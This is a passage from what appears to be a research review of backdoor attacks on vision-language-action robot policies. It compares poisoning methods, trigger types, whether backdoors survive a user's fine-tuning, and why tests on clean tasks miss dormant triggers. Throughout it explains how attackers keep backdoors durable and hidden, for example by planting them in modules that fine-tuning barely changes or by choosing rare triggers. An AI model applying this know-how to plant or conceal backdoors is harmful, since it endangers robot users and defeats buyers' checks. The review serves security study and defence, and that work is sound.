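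Here the attack success rate is the share of triggered rollouts in which the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds of the trigger appearing. It includes only rollouts that get far enough for the trigger to be applied, which in the simulator is when the robot lifts the object. Altering 0.31% of the 432 training demonstrations, which is one or at most two, gave a rate of 98.7%, averaged over three training runs.

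On clean tasks, the backdoored policies' success rate was 99.2% of the sound policy's.

A phrase in the instruction was a much less reliable trigger with this few altered demonstrations. The rate averaged 31.2% with a standard deviation of 53.1 points, which is possible only if one of the three training runs learned the trigger and the other two barely did. With 5% of the demonstrations altered, the phrase worked every time. This helps explain why phrases look stronger in *AttackVLA*, which altered 4%. Measured by how often the arm stays in a static state, the phrase version of this attack averaged 94.9% across three VLA models and the image version 88.3%.

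The visual backdoor carried over to tasks that were not in the poisoned data. Xu, Li and colleagues trained a policy on LIBERO-Spatial and tested it on LIBERO-Goal without further training. The trigger opened the gripper in 96.3% of the 134 rollouts in which the robot lifted an object. GoBA's trigger had failed in tasks without an altered demonstration, perhaps because fetching a box takes many movements, whereas opening the gripper takes one.

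The attack depended on where the mark appeared in the image. When the mark moved to the centre, where it had never appeared in training, the success rate fell to 0.5%. On a physical Franka arm, with a blue cube as the trigger, the attack worked in only 20% of 200 trials. Xu, Li and colleagues link this to the first result, because the cube stayed still on the table but its position in the image changed as the camera moved.

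*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* found that a similar backdoor was far more reliable on real machines. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues trained a policy for a FANUC arm and an xArm 6 on two tasks, sorting screws by colour and collecting parts from a table. They altered 5 demonstrations, a tenth of the dataset, changing only one segment of each so that the robot dropped a part while lifting it. The triggers were objects commonly found in an industrial workspace.

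| Task | Arm | Clean trials completed | Triggered trials with the attacker's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour sorting | FANUC | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Colour sorting | xArm 6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Collecting parts | FANUC | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Collecting parts | xArm 6 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Eight successes in ten trials could plausibly come from a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%, and the results include no untampered policy for comparison. Across all four conditions, however, the robots completed 37 of 40 clean trials and carried out the attacker's behaviour in 36 of 40 triggered ones, so the backdoors clearly worked and left the policies competent.

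### Longer sequences and chosen mistakes

For BackdoorVLA, the targeted attack in *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced the movements in some demonstrations with a complete sequence from another LIBERO task. They also added a trigger, which combined an object in the images with a phrase in the instruction. The attack succeeds only if the robot reproduces the whole sequence when the trigger is present. The table gives the clean success rate, then the targeted attack success rate, each averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

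| Model | Object only | Phrase only | Object and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 91.8% / 50.4% | 92.4% / 86.4% | 87.6% / 75.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 57.2% / 46.8% | 60.7% / 58.7% | 61.0% / 51.6% |
| π0-fast | 77.8% / 41.5% | 76.6% / 55.0% | 75.5% / 48.2% |

Using both triggers was less effective than using the phrase alone. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two interfere with each other during learning. Some attacks also failed more often than the averages indicate. With an object as the trigger, OpenVLA carried out the attacker's sequence in 98.9% of rollouts on LIBERO-Object but only 5.3% on LIBERO-Goal. On the ten long tasks, the combined trigger averaged 28.1% across the three models. Li, Zhao and colleagues blame the variety of those tasks and the small number of altered demonstrations for each.

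Longer training didn't always help the attacker. The targeted success rate rose at first and then declined. They argue that further training on mostly clean data probably weakened the association with the trigger.

A physical Franka arm carried out the attacker's sequence in 50% of triggered trials. In one version it put a piece of fried chicken on a plate, and in the other it threw the chicken in a bin. Clean success was 60%, but the main results include no figure for an untampered policy on the same arm, so it is unclear how much the backdoor reduced clean success.

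*TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the policy fail in a specified way when the instruction starts with a harmless-sounding phrase. The four kinds of failure are closing the gripper too early, grasping beside the object, opening the gripper too early and releasing beside the target. Each has a set displacement, so the robot might, for instance, close its gripper a certain distance short of the bottle.

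A triggered rollout counts as a success for the attacker only if the mistake happens in nearly the right place:

‖d − Δ‖₁ < γ

Here d is the displacement between the robot's hand and the target when the gripper first closes or first opens, depending on the type of failure. Δ is the displacement that the attacker chose, and γ is the tolerance. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences along the three axes. If the robot misses the bottle on a side the attacker didn't choose, it has failed at its task, but the miss doesn't count as a successful attack.

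If an attacker only poisons the data, the policy may learn to ignore the trigger phrase. The phrase is present throughout an altered demonstration, but most of the demonstration is identical to the original, so the policy sees the phrase paired mostly with normal behaviour. In one example, only 23 movements differ. TrapVLA reduces this problem by training the model on pairs of clean and altered demonstrations, with an added objective that emphasises the difference between their movements. This objective requires control over the training, so someone who only supplies data could not carry out the attack.

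Liu, Lin and colleagues tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT in two simulators and also ran tests on real robots. They report that the policies produced all four failures reliably and largely kept their performance on clean tasks.

### A pose as the trigger

The trigger can be the starting angles of the arm's joints rather than something the camera sees or the user types. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) altered some of the demonstrations used for fine-tuning, pairing a slightly shifted starting pose with movements that made the task fail. Lighting and viewing angle can change how a trigger object looks, but they don't affect joint angles. Someone still has to put the arm in that pose, and Guo and colleagues suggest that a maintenance technician could do so during calibration.

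The experiments covered five policies on five tasks with a small physical arm, the SO101. The policies were OpenVLA, π0, SmolVLA and two smaller models that learn by imitation. The attack success rate exceeded 90%, with no reported loss on ordinary tasks. The attacker aimed only to make the task fail, for example by making the robot miss the bin or drop the object on the way.

Guo and colleagues propose a legitimate use for the same mechanism. A dataset's owner could include such a pose as a watermark, then check whether someone else's policy was trained on the data by running that policy on a robot that starts in the pose.

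### Why these policies stayed competent

Altered demonstrations can therefore plant a dormant backdoor without separate training stages, so the failures in *BadVLA* must have had a more specific cause than data poisoning itself.

The model probably doesn't explain the difference, because GoBA, DropVLA and BackdoorVLA also attacked OpenVLA or its OFT variant. The type of trigger doesn't explain it either. The two methods in *BadVLA* failed whether the trigger was a mug, a stick or a block of pixels, whereas DropVLA worked with a flat mark drawn on the image.

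The labels are the most likely cause. *AttackVLA* writes the training loss for its attack like this:

L = − average of log π(a | o, l) − average of log π(a* | o*, l*)

The first average covers clean demonstrations and the second covers altered ones, whose movements are a*. Both terms have the same sign, so training raises the probability of the demonstrated movement in a clean scene and of a* in a triggered one. If the policy can tell the two kinds of scene apart, both terms can be small at once.

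The joint loss that Zhou, Tie and colleagues began with has no such stopping point. Its second term keeps falling as the probability of the correct movement approaches zero, so training can always reduce the loss by lowering that probability further. Random labels create a different problem because their part of the loss can never become small, whereas a person's movements towards a box are as learnable as any other demonstration.

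Xu, Li and colleagues found a related problem in DropVLA. Their version of OpenVLA predicts several movements at once, so each moment of a demonstration appears in several overlapping training examples. Careless editing can give the same moment conflicting labels and destabilise training, so they kept the labels consistent.

State Backdoor illustrates the difference between consistent labels and targeted behaviour. Like BadVLA, it is meant only to cause failure, but it pairs the trigger with movements that the attacker chose. Guo and colleagues report that it left clean performance intact.

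The evidence isn't conclusive because no study changed only the labels. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues; Xu, Li and colleagues; and Li, Zhao and colleagues also used different triggers, amounts of altered data and training procedures from those in *BadVLA*. Chen and colleagues found that existing data-poisoning attacks ruined success on clean tasks, so the outcome may also depend on details of fine-tuning that these papers don't isolate. Joint training with consistent labels works in several published set-ups, but it may not work in others.

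### Disruption and plausible misbehaviour

*TMT* (2026) compares three of these backdoors on the same LIBERO task, putting a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket. With its trigger present, the BadVLA policy moves the robot away from both cans. The GoBA policy makes the robot approach the box with the toxic label, grasp it and carry it away. In the DropVLA rollout, the robot approaches a can normally, but the gripper opens and interrupts the task.

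The difference arises because the BadVLA policy learned nothing about how to move in triggered scenes, while the GoBA policy learned to imitate a person's smooth, purposeful movements from altered demonstrations of such scenes. The same kinds of movements occur in ordinary work, and they are wrong here only because the user asked for something else.

DropVLA lies between the two. Opening the gripper is a normal movement at the end of almost every task, and the attacker changes only its timing. This fits the comparison in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, where far fewer of DropVLA's movements than of BadVLA's stood out as unusual.

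A deviation can also be too small to notice in any single movement. Many VLA models predict several relative movements from one image, so small errors add up before the robot gets a new view, and *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues) exploits this. If eight movements are each off by 2 millimetres in the same direction, the hand ends up 16 millimetres from where it should be, which can be enough to miss an object.

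Conventional safety systems have difficulty catching plausible misbehaviour. An industrial controller can stop an arm that exceeds its limits on speed, torque or contact force. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues designed their attack to stay within those limits, and give examples of errors that would pass, such as putting a battery in backwards or a part in the wrong container. Liu, Lin and colleagues write that a person may not suspect an attack when the robot grasps slightly to one side, because clean policies make the same mistake.

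A targeted backdoor needs examples of the chosen behaviour, and it can be only as skilful as the policy that carries it out, which is why OpenVLA often reached for GoBA's box but failed to move it correctly. BadVLA avoids both limits, and the disruption it causes may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a production line, but making the robot move a particular object requires a targeted backdoor.

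### Training data from world models

Someone who watches videos of poisoned demonstrations can see the robot doing the wrong thing. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that removes this evidence. A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, usually as video. Developers use world models to turn a limited number of real demonstrations into many artificial ones, or in place of a simulator.

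In one attack scenario, a company sells demonstrations that show a robot working safely. The company has changed the video frames too slightly for people to notice and left the recorded movements untouched. A policy trained directly on this data would be safe. The changes take effect only when the buyer feeds the videos to a world model.

The first version targets world models that generate video from a written description. The altered frames make the model generate video as if the buyer had typed a different, dangerous instruction. A second network then estimates which movements would have produced that video, and the result becomes a training demonstration. A trigger object placed in the original scene would appear alongside the dangerous behaviour, so the policy could learn to associate the two.

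Rathbun and colleagues tested this mainly on Cosmos-Predict 2.5. The model was easier to manipulate when the buyer's instruction was vague or the scene was somewhat unlike its training data. Precise instructions should therefore help the buyer, but the seller chooses the scenes and can pick unfamiliar ones.

The second version targets world models that predict the result of each movement and can serve as a practice environment for reinforcement learning. When the trigger is present, the altered frames corrupt the predictions unless the policy chooses the attacker's movement. The policy learns to choose that movement because every other movement leads to bad results.

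The evidence is stronger for the second version, which produced a complete backdoor in a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Rathbun and colleagues describe it as the first backdoor planted solely through a world model's inputs. For VLA models, they offer a proof of concept and argue that the generated demonstrations should have the same effect as ordinary poisoned ones. This is reasonable given GoBA and DropVLA, but generated video may contain errors that weaken the association with the trigger. The attack also assumes that the seller has full access to the buyer's world model, which is plausible for widely used public models because few robotics companies could afford to replace them with their own.

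### A real robot that learned by reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from rewards instead of imitating demonstrations, so an attacker has to get the unwanted movement rewarded. *TrojDRL* did this by altering the rewards during training.

In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested such backdoors on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They trained the policy in simulation and then ran it on the physical robot. The policy used camera images and distance readings from a laser scanner. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. When the patch was in view, the robot was meant to turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight ahead, possibly into an obstacle.

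The backdoored policy reached the goal in 89.1% of clean trials, compared with 91.1% for a policy without the backdoor. It carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour in 83.5% of triggered trials. With a second learning algorithm, the backdoored policy succeeded in 90.7% of clean trials, compared with 93.4% without the backdoor, and carried out the attacker's behaviour in 76.3% of triggered trials. The two attack rates exclude triggered trials in which the policy did anything else.

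Three earlier attacks did much worse on the same robot, with success rates between 21.3% and 57.0% for the first algorithm. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the laser scanner. The attacker can alter the camera image but not the scanner's distance readings, which differ between runs, so the policy receives a fixed patch as part of a different overall observation each time. Their method trains the policy on a range of patch appearances, so its response depends less on any one combination of patch and distance readings.

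Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can alter only a small share of the training data, but their method also adds a term to the training loss that teaches the policy the attacker's movement in triggered scenes. Someone who only supplied data couldn't change the loss, so the 83.5% result is evidence of what an attacker who controls the training can achieve on a real robot.

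## Whether a backdoor survives the user's own fine-tuning

Most studies so far have tested backdoored policies exactly as the attacker left them, but most users would first fine-tune the downloaded model on their own demonstrations. These contain no trigger, so many users would expect the fine-tuning to remove the backdoor.

Fine-tuning on clean data may weaken a backdoor, because a neural network that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones when training changes weights that the tasks share. But clean fine-tuning doesn't target the backdoor. Its loss, like that of BadVLA's stage II, doesn't depend on what the policy does in triggered scenes, so any change in the trigger response is a side effect. LoRA also leaves the original weights unchanged, so a backdoor in them persists unless the added matrices happen to counteract it.

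### Two conflicting results

In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues started with four backdoored OpenVLA policies, each trained on one LIBERO suite. Each policy had 0% clean success on the other three suites. The researchers then fine-tuned the policies on those suites and tested the trigger again.

They report average attack success rates (ASR) between 90.6% and 97.9%, using the definition that compares a policy with a sound baseline. These averages include the suite on which each policy already worked, where the figures did not change. The table shows the three new suites separately.

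| Original suite | Reported average ASR | ASR, three new suites | Clean success, three new suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 90.6% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 95.3% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 97.9% | 97.7% | 93.9% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 94.8% | 93.0% | 91.1% |

These scores understate how durable the trigger was. The lowest, 71.2%, belongs to the policy trained on the ten long tasks and then fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal. It succeeded in 70.0% of clean rollouts there, compared with 98.3% for the baseline. The score equals the ratio of those two rates, which again means that every triggered rollout failed. That was true in ten of the twelve combinations of old and new suite. In the other two, the cap at 100% could hide one or two triggered successes in 60 rollouts. The second round of training therefore had almost no effect on the trigger, and the scores vary because some policies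 learned their new tasks better than others.

By contrast, *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that policies backdoored with BadVLA were much less vulnerable after fine-tuning on clean data. The paper compared BadVLA with its own attack, INFUSE, after this fine-tuning. BadVLA's attack success rate averaged 31.7% for OpenVLA on LIBERO, 39.4% for SpatialVLA in the SimplerEnv simulator and 36.6% on a physical Franka arm. For π0.5 on LIBERO, it was 45.2%.

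With a score of 31.7%, the backdoor still works in some settings. On LIBERO-Spatial, the fine-tuned OpenVLA policy succeeded in 92.4% of clean rollouts and 54.0% of triggered ones, so the trigger eliminated about four in ten of its successes. On LIBERO-Goal, the trigger lowered success only from 75.5% to 67.8%, and most of the 22.9% ASR there comes from the policy's weaker performance on clean tasks.

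### What differed in the second round of training

Both groups defined ASR the same way, and the gap is too large to be chance. The most likely explanation is that the second round of training could change different parts of the model in each study.

For OpenVLA, stage I of BadVLA changes only the projector, the small network between the image encoders and the language backbone. Stage II freezes the projector and trains the rest of the model on clean data. Zhou, Tie and colleagues do not state which modules they froze when they fine-tuned the policies again. If they froze the projector again, it would have kept displacing the features of triggered images however long the training lasted, which would explain why almost every triggered rollout still failed.

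An unsuspecting user has no particular reason to freeze the projector. Zhou, Wei and colleagues criticise BadVLA for assuming that the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning. This is true of stage II, which the attacker runs, and would also be true of the later test if the projector stayed frozen. But their main text describes the user's training only as fine-tuning on clean data from the new tasks, without specifying which modules it updated or exactly how they set up the BadVLA comparison.

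The frozen-projector explanation therefore remains a conjecture. Running the BadVLA test with the projector frozen and again with it unfrozen would show whether the explanation is right.

In both BadVLA and INFUSE, the researchers controlled the second round of training, but the two papers assume different attack scenarios. BadVLA's attacker is a training service that delivers a finished policy, so further training by the customer is not part of the main attack. INFUSE's attacker publishes a base model and never sees the user's data or training.

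Both groups fine-tuned OpenVLA on similar data, LIBERO demonstrations without triggers, and tested it on the same four suites. But Zhou, Wei and colleagues started from models backdoored during training on LIBERO-90, the benchmark's 90 short tasks, rather than on one of the four test suites. They also fine-tuned SpatialVLA on Bridge, a separate collection of robot demonstrations, and BadVLA faded about as much there as on LIBERO. This makes the choice of clean data a less likely cause.

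The version of OpenVLA probably doesn't explain the conflict either. Zhou, Wei and colleagues measured parameter changes on OpenVLA-OFT, which has a separate action head. The formulas in *BadVLA* describe the original model, but the paper's backdoor-free baseline succeeded in at least 95.0% of rollouts on every suite. Published success rates collected in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* are 94.5% to 98.4% for OpenVLA-OFT and only 53.7% to 88.4% for the original, so the *BadVLA* baseline was probably trained with something close to the OFT recipe.

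The difference in triggers is harder to rule out as an explanation. *BadVLA*'s test probably used the pixel-block trigger, since its clean success rates match those of the policies with that trigger, while Zhou, Wei and colleagues used objects such as a blue mug. In *BadVLA*, a mug worked nearly as well as the block before any further training, but the results don't show whether both triggers survive that training equally well.

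### Which parts fine-tuning changes

INFUSE starts from a measurement of ordinary fine-tuning. Zhou, Wei and colleagues adapted OpenVLA-OFT to the four LIBERO suites and to real-world demonstrations, then compared each module before and after. The simplest of their three measures is the average change per weight:

Dᵢ = average over the weights in module i of |θ_after − θ_before|

Here θ is the value of a weight. The second measure gives more importance to weights that strongly affect the loss. The third compares the module's internal activations on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning, because a module's weights can change without much change in what it does.

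During fine-tuning, the vision backbone, the projector and the language backbone changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the proprioceptive projector, which feeds the robot's joint readings into the model. This makes sense because the action head has to produce movements for a particular robot and task, while the vision and language parts already recognise bowls and understand instructions. INFUSE plants its backdoor only in the parts that change little, so that later training has little effect on it.

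The average per weight can understate how much a change matters, because tiny changes can add up across the billions of weights in the language backbone. Small changes can also greatly affect task performance, as the drop in OpenVLA's success with a frozen vision encoder suggests. The size of the change depends on the training recipe, so a user who retrained every weight for longer might see a different pattern.

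Better evidence comes from Zhou, Wei and colleagues, who varied where they planted the backdoor and then fine-tuned each version on clean data. Average ASR after fine-tuning was 95.3% with the backdoor in the stable modules, 42.2% in the whole model and 10.8% in the modules that fine-tuning changes most. Even 10.8% overstates how much of the backdoor survived. On LIBERO-Object, that last policy succeeded in 76.0% of clean rollouts and 77.5% of triggered ones, so the trigger had no visible effect. Its 15.3% ASR there came from its poor performance on clean tasks.

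The whole-model result is less obvious, because that version could also use the stable modules. Part of the response probably ended up in the action head, where later training disrupted it, but the experiment doesn't test this.

A backdoor's location in the model can't fully explain whether it survives fine-tuning. BadVLA's trigger response starts in the projector, one of the stable modules, yet it faded in the INFUSE experiments. Perhaps stage I changes the projector so little that a small later change is enough to undo much of it. Another possible reason is that INFUSE trains on demonstrations of what to do in triggered scenes, while BadVLA relies on the rest of the model being unable to handle displaced features. Further training could make the model somewhat better at handling them. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

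### How much of INFUSE survived

The table shows average results after clean fine-tuning.

| Model and setting | Sound, clean success | INFUSE, clean success | INFUSE, ASR | BadVLA, clean success | BadVLA, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 87.1% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% | 85.9% | 88.5% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.7% | 40.8% | 91.7% | 41.3% | 39.4% |
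| OpenVLA-OFT, physical Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 79.8% | 28.0% | 36.6% |

The strongest results are for OpenVLA on LIBERO, where the INFUSE policy almost matched the policy without a backdoor on clean tasks but succeeded in only 3.1% of triggered rollouts. The backdoor was easier to notice on π0.5, because clean success was about 6 points below that of the policy without a backdoor.

The other two settings are less informative because the sound policies performed poorly. In SimplerEnv, the sound SpatialVLA succeeded in 16.7% to 29.2% of rollouts on three of the four tasks. The fourth task, putting an eggplant in a basket, is more informative because the sound policy always succeeded without the trigger, as did the BadVLA policy. With the trigger, BadVLA's success rate fell to 44.0%, and INFUSE's fell from 96.0% to zero.

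On the Franka arm, the three tasks were knocking an object over, covering one with a towel and putting one in a box. The policy without a backdoor failed about seven times in ten. INFUSE's success rate fell from 28.3% without the trigger to 5.3% with it. The effect is clear, but the 79.8% figure measures a drop from a success rate that was already low.

In their study of defences, Fu and colleagues used INFUSE as one of the test cases for a detector and found that it again survived clean fine-tuning. On LIBERO-Spatial, their backdoored OpenVLA succeeded in 483 of 500 clean rollouts before fine-tuning and 488 after, and it failed all 500 triggered rollouts both times. The pattern was the same on LIBERO-Object, with 495 clean successes before and 490 after. On the other two suites they report only the fine-tuned policies, which also failed every triggered rollout.

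This is good evidence that the result wasn't specific to one lab. But Fu and colleagues followed INFUSE's published protocol, so they didn't test whether a different fine-tuning recipe would weaken the backdoor more. Their before-and-after comparison also covers only INFUSE, which leaves the conflict over BadVLA unresolved.

Both groups counted task failures. INFUSE trains the policy towards movements that the attacker chose, but neither result shows how often the robot still made those movements after fine-tuning. Zhou, Wei and colleagues plotted the path of the robot's hand for one comparison. Clean fine-tuning had partly corrected the triggered path, but it still differed visibly from a normal one. A backdoor that only makes the robot fail may well survive fine-tuning more easily than one that makes it do something specific.

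### A targeted backdoor under clean fine-tuning

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* tests whether a backdoor survives the user's fine-tuning in an OpenVLA-OFT model for LIBERO-Spatial. The backdoor makes the robot pick up the trigger object and put it on a plate. Each condition had 500 clean and 500 triggered rollouts.

| Clean fine-tuning | Clean success | Attacker's task completed with the trigger |
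|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 steps | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| 5,000 steps | 90.2% | 73.4% |

The researchers suggest that part of the decline reflects a general loss of manipulation skill. That fits the longer run, in which clean success also fell by 5 points. It fits the shorter run less well, because success on the attacker's task fell by 9 points while clean success barely changed. Some of the weakening therefore seems specific to the backdoor. But the extra 4,000 steps reduced clean success about as much as they reduced the attacker's success, so simply training for longer looks like a poor way to remove the backdoor.

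Chen and colleagues argue that a backdoor could survive better still if the attacker confined it to neurons that ordinary tasks rarely activate. Clean fine-tuning mostly changes the weights that the new task uses, so it should leave the others nearly as they were. This applies INFUSE's idea to individual neurons. But Chen and colleagues report no measurement of survival, and a user's new task might activate neurons that the attacker's sample of ordinary tasks did not.

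### What a user can infer

Clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, sometimes by a lot, but the user can't tell whether it has, because measuring the remaining effect requires the trigger, which only the attacker knows. The user can measure success on clean tasks, but this is weak evidence about the backdoor and can even be misleading. In the OpenVLA experiments by Zhou, Wei and colleagues, the INFUSE policy averaged 95.0% success on clean tasks after fine-tuning and the BadVLA policy 87.1%, yet INFUSE was the one that failed almost every time the trigger appeared.

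Replacing or heavily retraining the action head is not a reliable way to remove a backdoor. A new action head would remove a backdoor stored there, but the INFUSE results show that an attacker can put it in the vision and language parts, which users normally keep because they are the reason for downloading a large model. Fine-tuning a model from an unknown publisher therefore still requires trusting that publisher, even when every demonstration in the user's own dataset is clean.

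## Why tests on ordinary tasks do not reveal a dormant backdoor

In the fine-tuning experiments, the policies that did best on clean tasks sometimes had the strongest backdoors. Clean success is also a poor guide for a buyer who runs a policy exactly as delivered, because a clean rollout only measures how the policy behaves without the trigger.

### What a clean rollout measures

Suppose a backdoored policy gives each movement the same probability as a sound policy in every scene without the trigger. If both start from the same clean scene, their first movements come from the same distribution, so their second camera images do too, and so on to the end of the rollout. The two policies therefore have the same clean success rate. They also produce the same range of paths, speeds and near misses, so watching the robot more closely wouldn't help.

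Bayes' rule shows what the tester learns in this case:

odds of a backdoor after the test = odds before × P(results | backdoored) / P(results | sound)

Any set of results on clean tasks is equally likely whether or not the policy has a dormant backdoor. A tester who gave the policy a 1 in 50 chance of having one should therefore still say 1 in 50 after 500 or even 50,000 perfect clean rollouts.

Real backdoored policies match sound ones only approximately. Let ε be the largest difference, at any step, between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of movements. Over a rollout of T steps, their success rates on clean tasks can differ by at most T × ε. With 300 steps and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 3 percentage points. Small mismatches can therefore change the success rate more on long tasks, which may be why the backdoored π0.5's success rate dropped most on LIBERO's ten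 long tasks.

A backdoored policy can closely match a clean one on ordinary tasks because attackers train it to, as *BadVLA* does in both stages of its method. A buyer who measures success on clean tasks is therefore testing what the attacker optimised. Data poisoning has much the same effect, since most of the demonstrations are still clean.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same difficulty with the example of a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But random spot-checks miss wrong answers on inputs that are rare among ordinary applications, and the company can choose those inputs.

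### Meeting the trigger by accident

A tester might still come across the trigger by luck. If it turns up in a share q of rollouts, the chance of meeting it at least once in n independent rollouts is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in 1 of 1,000 rollouts, a test of 500 rollouts has a 39% chance of including it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 rollouts.

Even if the trigger appears during testing, the tester may not notice the backdoor. A policy with a 95% success rate fails about 25 times in 500 rollouts, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 5, so one extra failure would not stand out. The tester would have to suspect that this failure had a different cause from the rest, but in a triggered BadVLA rollout the arm drifts off course and misses, which looks much like an ordinary miss.

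Even a perfect score also leaves room for failures. If a policy never fails in 500 rollouts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6%. A robot that makes 1,000 attempts a day could still fail six times a day. This limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the buyer's workplace contains a mug that the test scenes did not, the 500 successes put no limit on how often the robot fails when it sees that mug.

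The attacker can also partly control q by choosing the trigger. A trigger common in kitchens would soon expose the backdoor there, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has reason to choose something rare and bring it when needed.

These calculations assume that rollouts are independent, but often they aren't. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, runs jobs one after another without resetting the scene, so each job depends on what earlier ones left behind. The paper warns that treating these jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty, and that the whole run should be the statistical unit. It does not yet compare any policies on the benchmark's seven tasks, so the number of runs needed to tell two policies apart is unknown.

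Dependence between jobs also makes a test less likely to include a trigger. Suppose a tester runs 500 jobs in ten runs of 50 and changes the objects on the table only between runs. The test then includes only ten sets of objects. If a trigger appears in 1 of every 1,000 sets, the chance of including it is 1%, compared with 39% if the objects changed for every job. But a trigger that did appear would be much easier to notice, because it could cause failures throughout a run.

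### How recent evaluations choose their scenes

Even a 1% chance may be too high an estimate, because many evaluations leave no room for unexpected objects. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), which compares ways to encode robot movements, follows the usual LIBERO protocol of running each task 50 times from the benchmark's fixed list of 50 starting states, for 500 rollouts per suite. Unless one of those states already contains the trigger, the policy will never encounter it, no matter how often the evaluation is repeated. On RoboTwin, another simulated benchmark, the paper uses 50 random starting conditions for each of three tasks.

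*Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses fixed random seeds to set the starting conditions in simulation, while on the physical robot an operator resets and randomises the scene before every rollout. Shuffling the objects that a task needs tests the policy on many layouts, but the operator is unlikely to add an unrelated purple block.

The same paper shows that statistical reporting has improved. It treats each rollout as a success-or-failure trial, starts by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and plots the distribution updated with the results. For 500 successes in 500 rollouts, this gives almost the same 0.6% limit as above. The plots show how uncertain the success rate is under the sampled conditions, but not how the policy would do under conditions that nobody sampled.

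Other evaluations use far fewer rollouts per task. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for general-purpose policies, runs each task 10 times. It calculates that the 95% confidence interval for a single task is about ±30 points when the true success rate is near 50%, and ±19 points when it is near 90%. *RoboLab* therefore reports only totals across tasks, and recommends at least 100 rollouts per task to resolve differences below 10 points.

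Many papers don't give enough information to work out these intervals. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 learning methods for multi-fingered robot hands. Only 70 of the papers stated how many trials a success rate came from. Of the 98 that defined success, no two used the same definition. One counted a grasp as successful if the object stayed 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another required half a second. Policies for simple grippers may be better documented, but a buyer comparing two published success rates should first check that they count the same thing.

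Consistent test conditions make comparisons between policies fair, but they can also exclude a backdoor's trigger. In their tests on a physical arm, Fu and colleagues started from fixed configurations and returned the arm to the same home pose before each rollout. Such a test would never activate a backdoor like State Backdoor, which responds to an unusual starting pose.

Li and colleagues observe in their survey of VLA safety that safety benchmarks lag behind the models' capabilities, and list standardised evaluation as an open problem.

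### Comparing with a sound policy

Since real backdoors usually match sound policies imperfectly, a tester who has a sound policy for comparison could look for a small loss of clean success. The number of rollouts needed grows quickly as the loss shrinks. A standard approximation for the number per policy is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. The constants give a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The table assumes a sound policy that succeeds 95% of the time.

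| Backdoored policy's clean success rate | Rollouts needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 85% | about 140 |
| 90% | about 430 |
| 93% | about 2,200 |
| 94% | about 8,150 |
| 94.5% | about 31,000 |

At one minute per rollout, 8,150 rollouts on a physical arm would take almost six days without a break, and the tester would have to do this for both policies. With 500 rollouts per policy, the smallest loss a tester could reliably detect is a little under 5 points. Starting both policies from the same scenes lets the tester compare them scene by scene, which helps if they tend to fail on the same scenes.

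The results in *BadVLA* probably come from much smaller samples. Its appendix doesn't give the number of rollouts. The LIBERO success rates fit 60 rollouts per condition, except for a rate of 92.5% in a test with compressed images. That rate would fit 37 successes in 40, so the sample size may have varied. With 60 rollouts, a measured rate of 95.0% is compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 98%, and a measured rate of 96.7% with a true rate from about 89% to 99%. A test of that size could reliably detect only a drop in success rate of about 17 percentage points or more.

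The paper's data show how much these rates vary by chance. As the researchers added increasing noise to the camera images, the backdoored policy's clean success on LIBERO-Goal went from 95.0% to 93.3%, 100.0%, 88.3% and then 91.7%. Moderate noise is unlikely to have raised the policy's true success rate to 100%.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, a 2024 guide, makes the same point with a robot that handles pancakes. One policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, a gap of almost 19 percentage points, but the data could not rule out that the two were equally good. Ten times as many attempts with the same success rates would have been enough to rule that out.

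### A backdoor that was not fully dormant

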